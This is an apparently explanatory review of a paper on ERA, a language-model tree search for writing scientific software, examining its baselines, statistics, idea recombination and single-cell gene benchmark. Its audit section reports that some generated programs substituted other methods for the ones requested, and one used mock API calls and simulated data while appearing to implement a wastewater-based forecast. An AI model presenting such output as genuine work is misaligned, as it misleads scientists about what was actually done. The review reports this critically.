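A search can saturate even when the problem has a better solution. The ERA team describes saturation as the point where the model can't improve the score any further "given the way we are searching". For example, the first search for their general time-series forecasting program reached an error of 0.82. The team then allowed the program more preset configurations and advised the model to use a library of public holidays, and a new search brought the error down to 0.77. A final run of 500 nodes reached 0.734. The same language model found these improvements after people had changed the instructions and started new searches.

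The authors also noticed, as an amusing aside, that when the model has trouble raising the score it starts to improve the code instead.

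## Whether the search beats simpler ways of using a language model

The simplest alternative to ERA is *best-of-N*, which means asking the language model for N independent programs, running them all and keeping the one with the best score. It needs no search tree, and all the programs can run at the same time, but extra attempts soon do little to improve the best score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 programs would on average be only about 0.65 standard deviations better than the best of 128.

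ERA changes the distribution it samples from by rewriting good programs, and an ordinary rewrite may score as well as a very lucky first attempt. But rewrites also tend to resemble the program they started from, so a search can use hundreds of attempts refining a mediocre method that a fresh start would have avoided. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger for a given model and task.

### The Kaggle benchmark

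*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* first compares ERA with simpler methods on 16 of Kaggle's "playground" competitions, which are practice contests on fairly simple data. The 16 come from the first 20 rounds of the 2023 season. Eight involve classification, such as predicting whether a patient will have a stroke. Six involve predicting a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, and two involve predicting sales or carbon dioxide emissions over time. Each method's score is its average percentile on the 16 public leaderboards, where a program at the 80th percentile beats about 80% of the entries.

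The paper shows these averages in a chart and gives only their order in the text. ERA did substantially better than both a single call to the model and the best of 1,000 calls. It also beat AIDE, an earlier system that normally rewrites the best program it has so far. Adding advice to the prompt improved ERA's results substantially.

The team tested giving ERA two kinds of advice. One was a set of standard tips for winning Kaggle competitions: try several types of model, combine their predictions, and look for leaks, which are traces of the answers in the data that competitors receive. The other was to write its own code for boosted decision trees instead of calling a library. Boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A referee objected that a home-made boosting library is hard to interpret and makes no use of what a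 data scientist knows about the problem. The authors replied that the standard libraries contain design choices made for older datasets, and that scores improved once ERA no longer had to follow them. The chart shows the advice only with ERA, so it doesn't show how much the same advice would have helped best-of-1,000.

The chart's error bars don't show whether one method reliably beats another. They give the standard deviation between competitions, not between repeated runs. Suppose ERA ranked five points above AIDE in every single competition. The error bars would still overlap if both systems did much better in some competitions than in others. The useful number would be the average difference within each competition, with its own error bar. (When the authors explained the error bars to the referees, they mentioned scores at the 85th and 75th percentiles, but only to illustrate how competitions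 can differ.)

The benchmark also favours ERA, because the team tuned the system on these same competitions. ERA's percentiles are therefore closer to training scores than to test scores.

The comparison with human competitors has two further problems. Kaggle bases the public leaderboard on one part of its hidden test data and the final ranking on another. Since ERA's scores came from Kaggle submissions, the public score was apparently used both to choose the winning program and to measure its performance. Competitors had also discussed their solutions online long before Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model may have learned from those discussions. Both problems also affect best-of-1,000, so they distort the comparison between sampling and search less.

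### The choice of AIDE as a rival

One referee called AIDE outdated and named Agent K, MLZero and AutoKaggle as stronger comparisons. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors explain that they chose AIDE because they had implemented it themselves. They considered the published results of MLZero and AutoKaggle weaker than their own, but called Agent K's impressive and similar to theirs. They said a detailed comparison was beyond the paper's scope because its purpose was to solve scientific problems, not to win on Kaggle. They had also left out their own best Kaggle results, which required combining several of ERA's models and putting examples from related competitions in the prompt.

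The referee was right that the field had moved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Google's MLE-STAR is designed to automate complex machine learning pipelines*, another Google system won medals in 63.6% of the competitions in a different Kaggle-based benchmark, where the previous best was 25.8%. Beating AIDE is therefore weak evidence of how ERA compares with the best systems of its time.

ERA's authors credit its lead over AIDE to its varied tree, which lets it backtrack when one line of rewriting stalls. That is plausible, but the two systems also give the model different instructions, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) varied both the search policy, which chooses a program to work on, and the operators, which are the ways of modifying that program. It tested greedy, tree-search and evolutionary policies on Kaggle tasks and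 found that high performance depended critically on how policy and operators worked together. ERA may therefore have beaten AIDE because of a better policy, better instructions or a better match between them.

### Five models on two scientific tasks

A second comparison tests ERA against best-of-N with five language models on two scientific tasks: merging single-cell gene data, where higher scores are better, and forecasting influenza, where lower scores are better. A positive gain in the table means that ERA did better.

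| Model | Gene data: best-of-N | Gene data: ERA | Gain | Influenza: best-of-N | Influenza: ERA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 0.0246 | 106.55 | 93.07 | 13.48 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 0.0203 | 95.73 | 87.98 | 7.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 0.0073 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | −0.0069 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 3.49 |
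| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 0.0180 | 92.39 | 72.70 | 19.69 |

ERA won nine of the ten comparisons, but some of those wins are small enough to be noise. Both gains with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are smaller than the typical variation between repeated searches (about 0.01 on gene data and about 1 on influenza). So is ERA's one loss, with GPT-5 on gene data. The gain of 3.49 with GPT-5 on influenza is hard to judge because the authors warn that GPT-5's results vary much more than the other models' but don't say by how much. The influenza gains with the other three models are far too large to be noise.

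The same three models gained 0.018 to 0.025 on gene data, or about twice the typical variation. Each score in the table is the best of three experiments. If 0.01 is the standard deviation of a single experiment, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so these gains are only 1.7 to 2.3 standard deviations from zero. The average gain over all five models is 0.013, which is about 2.7 standard deviations from zero if all five vary equally. Search probably helps on this task, though no single model's gain proves it. The authors add that significant improvements appear as much smaller changes in the score on the gene task than on influenza, so a gain of 0.02 may still matter to a biologist.

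All of these scores come from validation data. A search that gets a score after every program has more opportunity to overfit that data than independent sampling does, so a comparison on held-out data would be more convincing. The paper compares ERA's programs with human-written methods on held-out data, but not with best-of-N.

### How many programs each method ran

The paper is unclear about the size of this comparison. The table's caption gives N = 1,000 for best-of-N, while the methods section describes "N=128 ERA search nodes", and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

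If the caption and the methods section are both correct, ERA won nine of ten comparisons with about an eighth as many programs. The main text supports this reading because it also describes the alternative as the best of 1,000 attempts. But N normally stands for the number of independent samples, so the methods section could also mean that both methods ran 128 programs, in which case the caption is wrong.

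The cost comparison depends heavily on which reading is correct. On the gene task, an average ERA call to Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about 1.5 cents at Google's list prices, including about 1.0 cents for the reply. An independent call has a shorter prompt, because it contains no parent program or logs, but a reply of the same length would still cost 1.0 cents. So 128 ERA calls would cost about $2, and 1,000 independent calls would cost more than $10. At 8 minutes per program, running the programs would take about 17 machine-hours for ERA and 133 for best-of-N. If both methods ran 128 programs, ERA's tokens would cost up to about 50% more, and machine time would be similar.

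On the first reading, ERA is clearly the more efficient way to get a good program. On the second, its large gains on influenza would still be worth the extra tokens, but its small gains on gene data might shrink if best-of-N could use as many tokens.

### Search or a stronger model

Changing the model made more difference than adding the search. Independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an influenza score of 106.55. Adding search lowered it to 93.07, while switching to GPT-5 without search lowered it to 78.04. On gene data, GPT-5 without search scored higher than ERA with any of the five models. A scientist with access to a much stronger model may therefore do better to sample from it than to run a search with a weak one, if the budget allows.

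The authors expect search to matter less on any given task as models improve. They attribute GPT-5's result on gene data to first attempts that are already so good that the choice of method isn't important. They see search as a way to improve a model's results on tasks that are still difficult for it.

The table partly supports this view. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best independent samples on both tasks, and they gained the least from search. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a lucky best-of-N result raises the baseline and so shrinks the gain. Luck could explain the differences on the gene data, but those on influenza are too large.

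But a newer model doesn't always need search less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the authors describe as state of the art when the paper came out, gained more from search on influenza than any other model. Its independent samples ranked third of five, but with ERA it produced the best influenza score in the table. How much a model needs search seems to depend on how good its first attempts are on the particular task, and the newest model isn't necessarily the best at that.

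If best-of-N really had 1,000 attempts, there may be another reason it beat the search with GPT-5 on gene data. When a model's first attempts vary widely in quality, 1,000 of them are more likely to include an outstanding one than the few that start a 128-attempt search. The paper reports only the best scores, so readers can't check how widely the attempts varied.

### What the referees asked for

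The best-of-N table was a late addition to the paper. In the first round of review, a referee asked for two best-of-N baselines with the same computing budget as ERA, one of them with human advice in its prompt. The referee argued that if ERA's advantage were marginal, it would be unclear why anyone should use the more complicated system.

The authors replied in February 2026 that they had already made such comparisons "extensively". They had tested best-of-N and greedy methods on Kaggle, with and without advice taken from summaries of the best human solutions. They said that tree search was significantly better, but gave no numbers. In April, after a discussion with the journal's editor, Brenner sent his final replies and a version of the paper with a table for the two scientific tasks. The table then covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the team added the other models before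 publication. The published review file contains no referee report on the table.

The table partly answers the request by showing that search beats plain sampling by a wide margin in several cases. But it doesn't match the two methods by cost, and it has no best-of-N baseline with added human advice. In February the authors described results with advice, and publishing them would fill some of this gap.

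The referee who asked about always rewriting the newest program was thinking of how most people use a language model, which is to request a program and then keep asking for a better one. *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* tests a simple version of this procedure on six Kaggle challenges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models. The message sent after the first answer was "The performance is not good enough. Further improve your answer," regardless of the program's score. A stronger version would include the score and the output logs, as ERA's prompts do.

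The authors gave the same reply to this question and the one about always rewriting the best program. They said the best way to think about it was to compare ERA with best-of-N, because ERA uses good answers to prompt the model for even better ones.

That explains why ERA should beat best-of-N, but it doesn't answer the referee. ERA differs from best-of-N in two ways: it shows the model earlier programs with their results, and it uses the PUCT rule to choose which program to show. A simpler method that always rewrites the newest or the best program also shows the model earlier work, without using PUCT. ERA's whole advantage over best-of-N could come from this feedback rather than from the PUCT rule. The authors tested greedy methods, which would bear directly on this question, so it is all the more regrettable that they didn't publish the numbers.

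The team's online search trees could supply some of the evidence. For each program that set a new record, a reader could check whether its parent was the best program at the time. If it nearly always was, a greedy search, which only ever rewrites the best program, might have done about as well. If many records came from lower-ranked parents, ERA's ability to backtrack was useful. This check wouldn't fully replace an experiment, because a greedy search would have sampled many rewrites that ERA never tried.

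### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have compared code evolution with simpler methods, though on other systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) uses two baselines that help separate the effect of feedback from that of selection. The first is independent sampling, as in best-of-N. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with a set of independently generated programs. It then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asks for another program.

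If a search beats the first baseline but not the second, its advantage comes from having earlier code in the prompt, and choosing programs by score adds nothing. ERA's published tests include only the first kind of baseline. The second would be easy to add because it needs only three settings of its own and its code fits in one file.

The study found that such baselines are competitive with code evolution. This is a good reason to doubt that an elaborate search is necessary, but it applies less strongly to ERA than to some other systems. According to the study, typical systems such as ShinkaEvolve have tens of settings, while ERA's selection rule has one constant. The rule therefore takes little effort to use, even if it adds only a little.

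What a comparison can show also depends on the task. In some tasks, such as the kissing problem, a mathematical puzzle about how many equal spheres can touch a central one, different methods can reach the same apparent limit, according to the study, which counts results as equal when they differ only by tiny numerical errors. If several methods find the best-known answer, the simple method was sufficient for that problem, but the tie doesn't show which method would do better on a harder one. Influenza forecasts leave more room for improvement, and the large gaps in ERA's table suggest that independent sampling had not reached the limit there.

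*TurboEvolve* (2026) gives an example of how to compare methods that use equal resources. TurboEvolve is a code-evolution system that has the model write several programs in one call. To test whether this helps, its developers replaced each such call with a group of separate calls for one program each. All the calls in a group included the same parent program, and none included feedback from the others. The developers compared the two methods in four ways: with equal input tokens, equal output tokens, equal total tokens and nearly equal numbers of programs.

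Comparing methods at equal input tokens can favour a different method than comparing them at equal numbers of programs. Separate calls send the same prompt repeatedly, so they produce fewer programs from a fixed number of input tokens. ERA's prompts are longer than independent ones, so ERA would use more tokens to produce the same number of programs. A fair test of ERA would also have to match machine time, which is the bigger expense on tasks such as the zebrafish one.

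## How ideas from papers are added and combined

The team tested each research idea by putting it in the prompt of a separate search. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes three sources of ideas: published methods, pairs of programs from earlier searches, and proposals from two other AI tools. The team used research ideas in four of its six scientific tasks, but it counted how many ideas from each source succeeded only for merging single-cell gene data and forecasting COVID-19 admissions.

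### Summaries of published methods

Single-cell gene data come in *batches*, such as the cells that one laboratory processed together. Technical differences between batches can make two cells of the same type look different. For each of nine published methods of removing these differences, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the paper and asked for a very short description and a list of steps that would be enough to reproduce the method. The team also told the model not to mention the method's name.

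The supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* prints the summary of BBKNN (batch balanced k-nearest neighbours), a method that changes how software builds the graph linking each cell to similar cells. In paraphrase, the steps are:

1. Take a cell and go through the batches one at a time.
2. In each batch, find the k cells that are closest to it.
3. Merge the cells from all the batches into one set of neighbours.
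4. Repeat for every other cell to complete the graph.

With three batches and k = 10, each cell gets 10 neighbours from each batch. An ordinary search for the 30 closest cells might take all 30 from the cell's own batch. The summary also includes the method's assumptions that the batches share cell types and that biological differences are larger than technical ones.

ERA's prompt includes this summary, not the paper, so the model has to decide how to prepare the data. In one BBKNN search, the model corrected the data with ComBat first, and that search produced the best program in the gene study.

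The ERA paper gives no reason for withholding the names. One likely reason is that BBKNN is also a Python package, and a model that saw the name might call the package instead of writing the method. But a model could still recognize BBKNN from such a specific description. TabVI is a better test of whether ERA can work from a description alone because it has no public code, and ERA's programs for it performed well.

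For COVID-19, the team used existing model descriptions instead of summarising papers. Research groups that send forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates, also send a short description of their model. The team turned eight of these descriptions into instructions by putting "Use a" or "Use an" in front of them. One three-sentence description describes a model that takes the fourth root of the admissions and predicts each value from the previous six, with the same coefficients for every location but a separate variance for each.

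ERA's versions beat the originals for eight of the nine gene methods and six of the eight COVID methods. In both COVID exceptions, the original model used outside data that ERA's version lacked. But the comparison favours ERA, which could try hundreds of programs against the gene benchmark's own metrics, while BBKNN was not designed to maximize that score.

### Hybrids of two programs

Recombination starts from programs ERA has already written. The team took the best program from each of two searches and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain how their main principles differed. The team then put the explanation in a new prompt and asked for a hybrid that would use the best parts of both programs and score higher than either. As printed, the prompt contains the explanation but not the two programs, so the new search has to write its own code from the written comparison.

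In COVID forecasting, for example, one hybrid combines the six-value model above with a seasonal model that uses admissions from the same time of year in previous years. It forecasts from recent admissions and uses the season to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. This is close to what the epidemiologist in the first section had in mind. Another hybrid gives seasonal statistics to boosted decision trees as extra inputs.

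The team tried every pair of methods, so it didn't have to guess which were promising. With $n$ methods there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The gene study had 11 *base methods* (the nine published ones, TabVI and a search without advice), which give 55 pairs, and the eight COVID methods give 28. Trying every pair wouldn't work for a whole field. The nearly 300 tools for merging single-cell data would make about 45,000 pairs, so someone would still have to choose which pairs to try.

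Of the 55 gene hybrids, 24 beat both parents, 22 beat one and 9 beat neither. If recombination did nothing and a hybrid's score came from the same distribution as its parents' scores, the hybrid would be equally likely to beat both, one or neither.

| Result for the gene hybrids | If recombination did nothing | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Beat both parents | 18 | 24 |
| Beat one parent | 18 | 22 |
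| Beat neither | 18 | 9 |

Recombination seems to help, mainly by making it less likely that a program is worse than both parents. It is less reliable as a way to improve on the better parent, since 31 of the 55 hybrids failed to do so. (The hybrids share parents, so they are not 55 independent trials, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence.)

The comparison also leaves out some failures. A program can run out of memory before the scorer has computed every metric, so the team compared each hybrid with its parents only on the metrics available for all three. The public leaderboard instead counts a missing metric as zero. Seven of the hybrids scored lower overall than a control that doesn't merge the data.

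In COVID forecasting, 11 hybrids beat both parents, out of 26 according to the main text or 28 according to the methods section and the supplement. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If recombination did nothing, about nine would still have beaten both parents, so the COVID result is weak evidence that recombination helps.

Neither study has a good control for the extra searching behind a hybrid. A gene hybrid starts from what two searches of 500 programs have found, and then gets its own search. The team could have given the better parent a second search, with an explanation of its own winning code in the prompt. If that had done as well as the hybrids, the benefit would have come from the extra searching rather than from combining two ideas.

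### Proposals from other AI tools

The team also took ideas from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, and Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. For the gene task, the team explained the problem and the metrics to Deep Research, warned it about memory limits and asked for ten "highly novel and creative ideas" with detailed notes on how to implement them.

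People then filtered the proposals and removed one gene method, but the paper doesn't give their criteria. Gemini rewrote the remaining ideas in the same format as the paper summaries, adding notes on strengths and weaknesses, and ERA ran a search for each. The yields below therefore cover only ideas that passed the human check.

The nine Deep Research ideas for gene data include a diffusion model, a graph neural network and several other kinds of neural network. The Deep Research ideas for COVID-19 include using wastewater data, simulating possible shocks to the forecast, and detecting when an epidemic enters a new phase.

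### How many ideas worked

A gene method counts as a success here if it beat every published method on the leaderboard of OpenProblems, a public benchmark. A COVID method had to beat the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many research groups. The last column comes from the team's inspection of the COVID code.

| Source of the idea | Gene data: successes | COVID-19: successes | COVID-19: code fully followed the idea |
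|---|---|---|---|
| Base methods | 6 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Hybrids | 29 of 55 | 10 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Deep Research | 4 of 9 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI co-scientist | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 40 of 87 | 14 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Hybrids made up 29 of the 40 successful gene methods, mostly because the team tried so many of them. They succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as the base methods, which succeeded 55% of the time. In COVID forecasting, 36% of hybrids succeeded, compared with 13% of base methods, but only one of the eight base methods succeeded, so a second success would have doubled the base methods' rate. The COVID test also covered only three weekly forecast dates, so a few unusual weeks could have changed the counts.

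The abstract describes all 40 gene methods as novel, which is generous because five are ERA's versions of published methods and one is the program from the search without advice. The hybrids also overlap a great deal, since each base method is a parent of ten of them.

The team tried to measure this variety by using a Gemini model to convert each program into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. Every pair of gene programs had a similarity above 0.85, where 1 means identical. Their average similarity to programs for an unrelated forecasting benchmark was 0.74. The gene programs share a function template and a data format, which probably raises their similarity, so the similarity scores can't be used to determine how many different ideas the 40 methods contain.

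### Whether the programs followed the ideas

A good score doesn't show that a program followed the idea in its prompt, so people read the code to check.

For gene data, the published audit covers 33 programs, from three searches for each of the 11 base methods. Three of the programs came from searches without advice and were given no idea to follow, though the audit marks them as following one. It marks 28 of the other 30 as following the idea. One of the two exceptions came from a search for LIGER, a method that looks for patterns of gene activity that the batches share, but the program used ComBat instead. The other came from a search for Scanorama and called an existing package for a different method.

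The paper has no such audit for the gene hybrids or the AI tools' gene proposals, which account for 34 of the 40 successes. Readers therefore don't know how many of those 34 programs used the ideas they started from.

The COVID audit covers every source, and the programs based on co-scientist designs followed their designs least closely. The inspectors judged that three of these programs partly followed their designs and one didn't follow its design at all. One design called for an ensemble of several kinds of model, including a graph neural network, but the program used boosted decision trees instead.

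Based on the supplement's chart, the program that didn't follow its design appears to be the only co-scientist success in COVID forecasting. Its name refers to a graph neural network, but the code uses boosted trees to predict from recent admissions. AI co-scientist therefore contributed little to the idea behind this success.

A program can follow an idea without using the data the idea depends on. The Deep Research program for wastewater data passed the audit even though it used mock API calls, which are stand-ins for requests to an online data source. Another program simulated the outside data on people's behaviour that its method needed. ERA's input contained only past admissions and state populations, so neither program could test whether the missing data would improve a forecast. A scientist who saw only the score and the name of the method could easily assume that the program had used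 real data.

The inspectors seem to have been more lenient with hybrids. Several hybrids had a neural network as one parent but used only boosted trees or simpler statistics, and the inspectors still marked them as following the idea. They marked a co-scientist design with a similar substitution only "partially". The leniency is somewhat justified because the hybrid prompt was to combine the best parts of both parents, which allowed the model to drop the rest. But it makes the figure of 27 of 28 less impressive than it looks.

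### Where the gains come from

On gene data, an ERA search given no research idea beat the leaderboard. Its program was similar to ComBat, a 2007 method that was the best published one on the benchmark. Two of the three searches without a research idea ended up using ComBat, as did the LIGER search that didn't follow its instructions and the BBKNN search that scored highest overall. ComBat or the program similar to it was a parent of 19 of the 55 hybrids. Many of the 40 successes may therefore depend on ComBat's method.

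Ideas from papers still seem to have improved the best result. The BBKNN program beat the one ERA found without advice. The team also found that correcting the data with ComBat first improved the published BBKNN package, so the combination helped apart from any improvements in ERA's code. ERA's contribution was to try a change that a biologist could have made by hand with existing tools.

The case for adding ideas is stronger in COVID forecasting. On the three test dates, the average error was 14.39 for the program from the search without ideas, 12.85 for the ensemble and 11.63 for the best hybrid. The authors say they chose these dates blindly and that the dates happened to fall in a bad period for the program without ideas, which had done better than the ensemble over the whole season.

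One referee in the peer review file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* concentrated on the gene task and was unimpressed by the kind of improvement ERA made. The referee observes that the best program implements one existing method and combines it with the previous leader. The referee considered the gain modest for the top program and minimal for most of the others, and would have preferred a completely different approach that won by a wide margin. The file contains no reply to this report.

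In their replies to other referees, the authors call ideas from the literature "critical" to inventing so many methods. This is reasonable, since almost all of the 87 gene searches started from such ideas or from proposals by AI tools. They also say that recombined methods are generally better than anything ever published, but that is too strong, because 26 of the 55 gene hybrids didn't beat the leaderboard.

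The best results came from combining known methods, as the referee says, and the authors also say that their most successful outcomes used top methods from the literature.

That doesn't make combinations worthless, since trying all 55 by hand would have taken a biologist a long time.

AI co-scientist's ideas may have been good despite their low yields. Its four COVID designs were complicated, and ERA didn't fully build any of them. ERA may also have failed to fully build some of the 12 gene ideas, only one of which succeeded. Auditing the gene programs would help separate poor ideas from good ones that a fairly cheap model couldn't implement.

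## Merging single-cell gene data from different laboratories

A cell copies the genes it is using into molecules of RNA. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these molecules, gene by gene, in each of thousands of cells, producing a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Biologists use these tables to discover new cell types, work out which genes regulate which, and choose drug targets. Laboratories have now sequenced hundreds of millions of cells, and merging their tables could reveal cell types that are too rare to study in any single dataset.

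Technical differences between laboratories, called batch effects, make their data difficult to merge. If one laboratory's chemistry captures more RNA than another's, its T cells may look more like its own B cells than like the other laboratory's T cells. *Batch integration* means removing these technical differences while keeping the biological ones.

### How a correction can erase biology

The simplest correction shifts each gene's values until every batch has the same average. Suppose T cells have a value of 10 for some gene and all other cells have 0. Laboratory A's sample is 80% T cells and laboratory B's is 20%. Both laboratories measure perfectly, so no correction is needed, but their averages are 8 and 2. Shifting both averages to 5 makes identical T cells look different, with values of 7 in A and 13 in B.

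Matching the averages can also remove a real biological difference. If one laboratory sequenced only patients and the other only healthy people, matching removes the average effect of the disease together with the technical effect. The table alone can't show how much of the difference between the laboratories' averages came from each.

### The OpenProblems benchmark

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* tests ERA on version 2.0.0 of a benchmark from OpenProblems, a community project that ranks methods for single-cell analysis. The benchmark applies 13 metrics to six datasets of human and mouse cells. In *Batch Integration*, Mueller, Luecken and Strobl allow a method to return a corrected gene table, an *embedding* (a short list of numbers describing each cell) or a graph that links similar cells.

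| What the metrics check | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether cells from different batches mix | iLISI, kBET, ASW batch, PCR, graph connectivity |
| Whether cells of the same type stay together | ARI, NMI, ASW label, cLISI, isolated label ASW, isolated label F1 |
| Whether other biological variation survives | Cell cycle conservation, HVG overlap |

iLISI is high when a cell's nearest neighbours come from many batches. PCR measures how much of the variation in the embedding still depends on the batch. ARI and NMI compare clusters of cells with the cell-type labels that came with the data.

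The raw metrics have different ranges, so the benchmark scales them using seven *control methods*. One control does no integration, some shuffle the cells, and others build the embedding from the cell-type labels. For each metric and dataset, the lowest control score $L$ becomes 0 and the highest, $U$, becomes 1. A method with raw score $x$ gets

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{x-L}{U-L}\right)\right)$$

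If the controls range from 0.2 to 0.9, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.5. The overall score is the average of all 78 results (13 metrics on six datasets), and a result that couldn't be computed counts as 0.

The controls also reveal a weakness of the benchmark. The ERA paper describes one of them, "Perfect embedding by celltype with jitter", as representing the best possible performance. This control places each cell according to its cell type label and adds a little random noise, so sick and healthy T cells would land in the same place. Most of the metrics can't detect the loss of this difference, because they are based only on batches and cell types. Cell cycle conservation is an exception, and ComBat, a real method, ranks above the "perfect" control on that metric.

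### How the team set up the test

The team looked for a search dataset that resembled the benchmark data but did not overlap with it. They required healthy human cells, at least 10 cell types, at least seven donors, and at least two measurement technologies that also appear in the benchmark. This left 22 candidates, and they picked one by hand. They drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from it, with similar mixtures of batches and cell types.

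Each search ran for 500 nodes on the first sample. For each base method, results on the second sample determined which of the three searches to use. The chosen programs then had their final test on the benchmark's 1,747,937 cells.

This test is demanding because a program tuned on 20,000 cells from healthy people had to work on much larger datasets, some of them from mice. But the test data did influence some of the team's choices. The nine published methods they chose to improve included the six that scored highest on the leaderboard. They also used final test scores to pick the best of their 87 methods, so luck probably inflates its lead slightly.

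Open Problems' *Batch integration* lists 19 methods, three of which repeat another method in a different programming language. Of the remaining 16, the team excluded scANVI and six *foundation models*, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many cells. That left nine methods.

### The results

Forty of ERA's 87 methods beat the leaderboard. The best came from a search based on BBKNN and scored 14% higher than ComBat, the previous leader. It equalled or beat the published BBKNN on all six datasets and on 11 of the 13 metrics.

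Scores vary by about 5% from run to run. The 14% lead is well above that, but a program that leads ComBat by only a few percent might fall behind it if the team repeated the search. The count of 40 is therefore less certain than the result for the best program.

### Inside the best program

The paper prints the program in full. It works as follows:

1. Scale every cell to a total of 10,000 counts, take logarithms, and rescale each gene to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
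2. Apply ComBat to remove differences between batches.
3. Use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to compress each cell's gene values into 100 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. These numbers are the embedding.
4. For each cell, find the 10 closest cells in every batch, merge the lists and keep the 50 closest cells overall.
5. Link each cell to those neighbours in both directions, giving every link the same weight.

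ComBat is a more careful version of the correction in the T-cell example. For gene $g$ in batch $b$, it estimates a shift $\gamma_{bg}$ and a spread $\delta_{bg}$, then replaces each standardized value $x$ with

$$x' = \frac{x - \gamma_{bg}}{\delta_{bg}}$$

A small batch gives unreliable estimates for a single gene, so ComBat pulls each estimate toward the average across all genes in that batch. The program gives ComBat only the batch each cell belongs to, so ComBat can still treat a difference in the mix of cell types as a technical effect.

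Step 4 follows BBKNN in combining the neighbours from all batches, but ERA's program then keeps only the closest 50. Suppose there are seven batches, and the program finds a cell's ten nearest neighbours in each. One of the ten from the cell's own batch is the cell itself, which the program discards, leaving nine. The other six batches supply 60 more, so at least 41 of the 50 neighbours it keeps must come from other batches, however far away they are.

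This works well when every batch contains the same types of cell. If only one laboratory sampled a type, most of that type's links will connect to cells of other types. The isolated label metrics test for this problem using cell types that occur in few batches. On isolated label F1, the published BBKNN ranks below the control that does no integration.

The best result in the study depended on a late rewrite, which added ComBat to the program at attempt 429 of 500. According to a comment in the code, the neighbour search "remains largely the same" but now uses ComBat-corrected data, so the model had already written most of the BBKNN part. Only one of the three BBKNN searches added ComBat in this way. Another applied a clustering method to the graph, and the third produced an embedding with UMAP, a method often used to plot single-cell data.

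### Why ComBat made a difference

To find out which steps mattered, the team ran an *ablation*, testing versions of the program with parts removed. They divided the program into rescaling the genes, ComBat followed by PCA, and the neighbour search, and ran each version three times. For versions with the neighbour search, they tried both ERA's code and the published BBKNN package. Using ComBat-corrected data was critical for both.

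According to the paper, the two methods remove different errors. ComBat removes differences that affect a whole batch in the same way, and the neighbour search handles differences local to certain kinds of cell. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring suggests a second one.

The published BBKNN returns only a graph. According to Mueller and colleagues, it has scores for six of the 13 metrics, and the other seven count as 0 in ERA's comparison. ERA's program returns a graph and an embedding, so it can also score on metrics that require an embedding. The embedding is the output of ComBat and PCA, and the neighbour search doesn't change it. Without ComBat, the embedding would be ordinary PCA output, which is all the "no integration" control provides.

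ComBat ranks near the top on the PCR metric, and the "no integration" control ranks near the bottom. Each metric contributes up to 1/13 of the overall score, or about 0.077, so adding ComBat can raise the score considerably through PCR alone.

Part of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from scoring like ComBat on some metrics and like BBKNN on others. That is still useful, because a biologist may want both a good embedding and a good graph, but it is weaker evidence that the two corrections improve each other.

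### Results that count as zero

Counting missing results as 0 puts a ceiling on a method's overall score. A method with only half of the 78 results can't score above 0.5, however good those results are. The ceilings below come from figures in the ERA paper and from Mueller and colleagues:

| Method | Results available | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| ERA's BBKNN, worst search | 30 of 78 | 0.38 |
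| ERA's TabVI, worst search | 45 of 78 | 0.58 |
| ERA's Scanorama, worst search | 57 of 78 | 0.73 |
| Published mnnCorrect | 14% | 0.14 |
| Published BBKNN | 45% | 0.45 |
| Geneformer, SCimilarity, scGPT (zero shot) | 59% each | 0.59 |
| scPRINT, scGPT (fine-tuned) | None | 0 |
| UCE | 86% | 0.86 |

ERA's searches on small samples don't eliminate programs that run out of memory or time on large datasets. A biologist who ran only one BBKNN search could have ended up with the program that failed on most of the benchmark. Testing each finalist once on a large dataset, even an unlabelled one, would catch many of these failures.

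The rule also makes some published methods easy to beat. Almost any version of mnnCorrect that runs to completion should score above 0.14. A fairer comparison of the methods themselves would use only the results that every version produced, and the paper charts this comparison for the published methods and their ERA versions.

The rule probably puts ERA at a disadvantage in the comparison with ComBat. ComBat returns a corrected gene table, so it can score on HVG overlap, which checks whether the most variable genes stay the same. Most methods have no score for this metric. In its prompt to Gemini Deep Research, the team listed the other 12 metrics and asked for an embedding, so ERA's programs probably got 0 for HVG overlap as well. If so, ERA's best program beat ComBat by 14% while scoring on one metric fewer.

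### Excluded methods and tuned settings

The authors say they did not use foundation models as starting points because these models do very poorly on the benchmark and need much more training data. Of the six foundation models, only UCE beats the control that does no integration. UCE is also the only one with few missing results, and two of the others have no results at all, so the low scores of the other five partly reflect failed runs. Open Problems' *foundation models* describes the performance of such models as "yet to be fully established".

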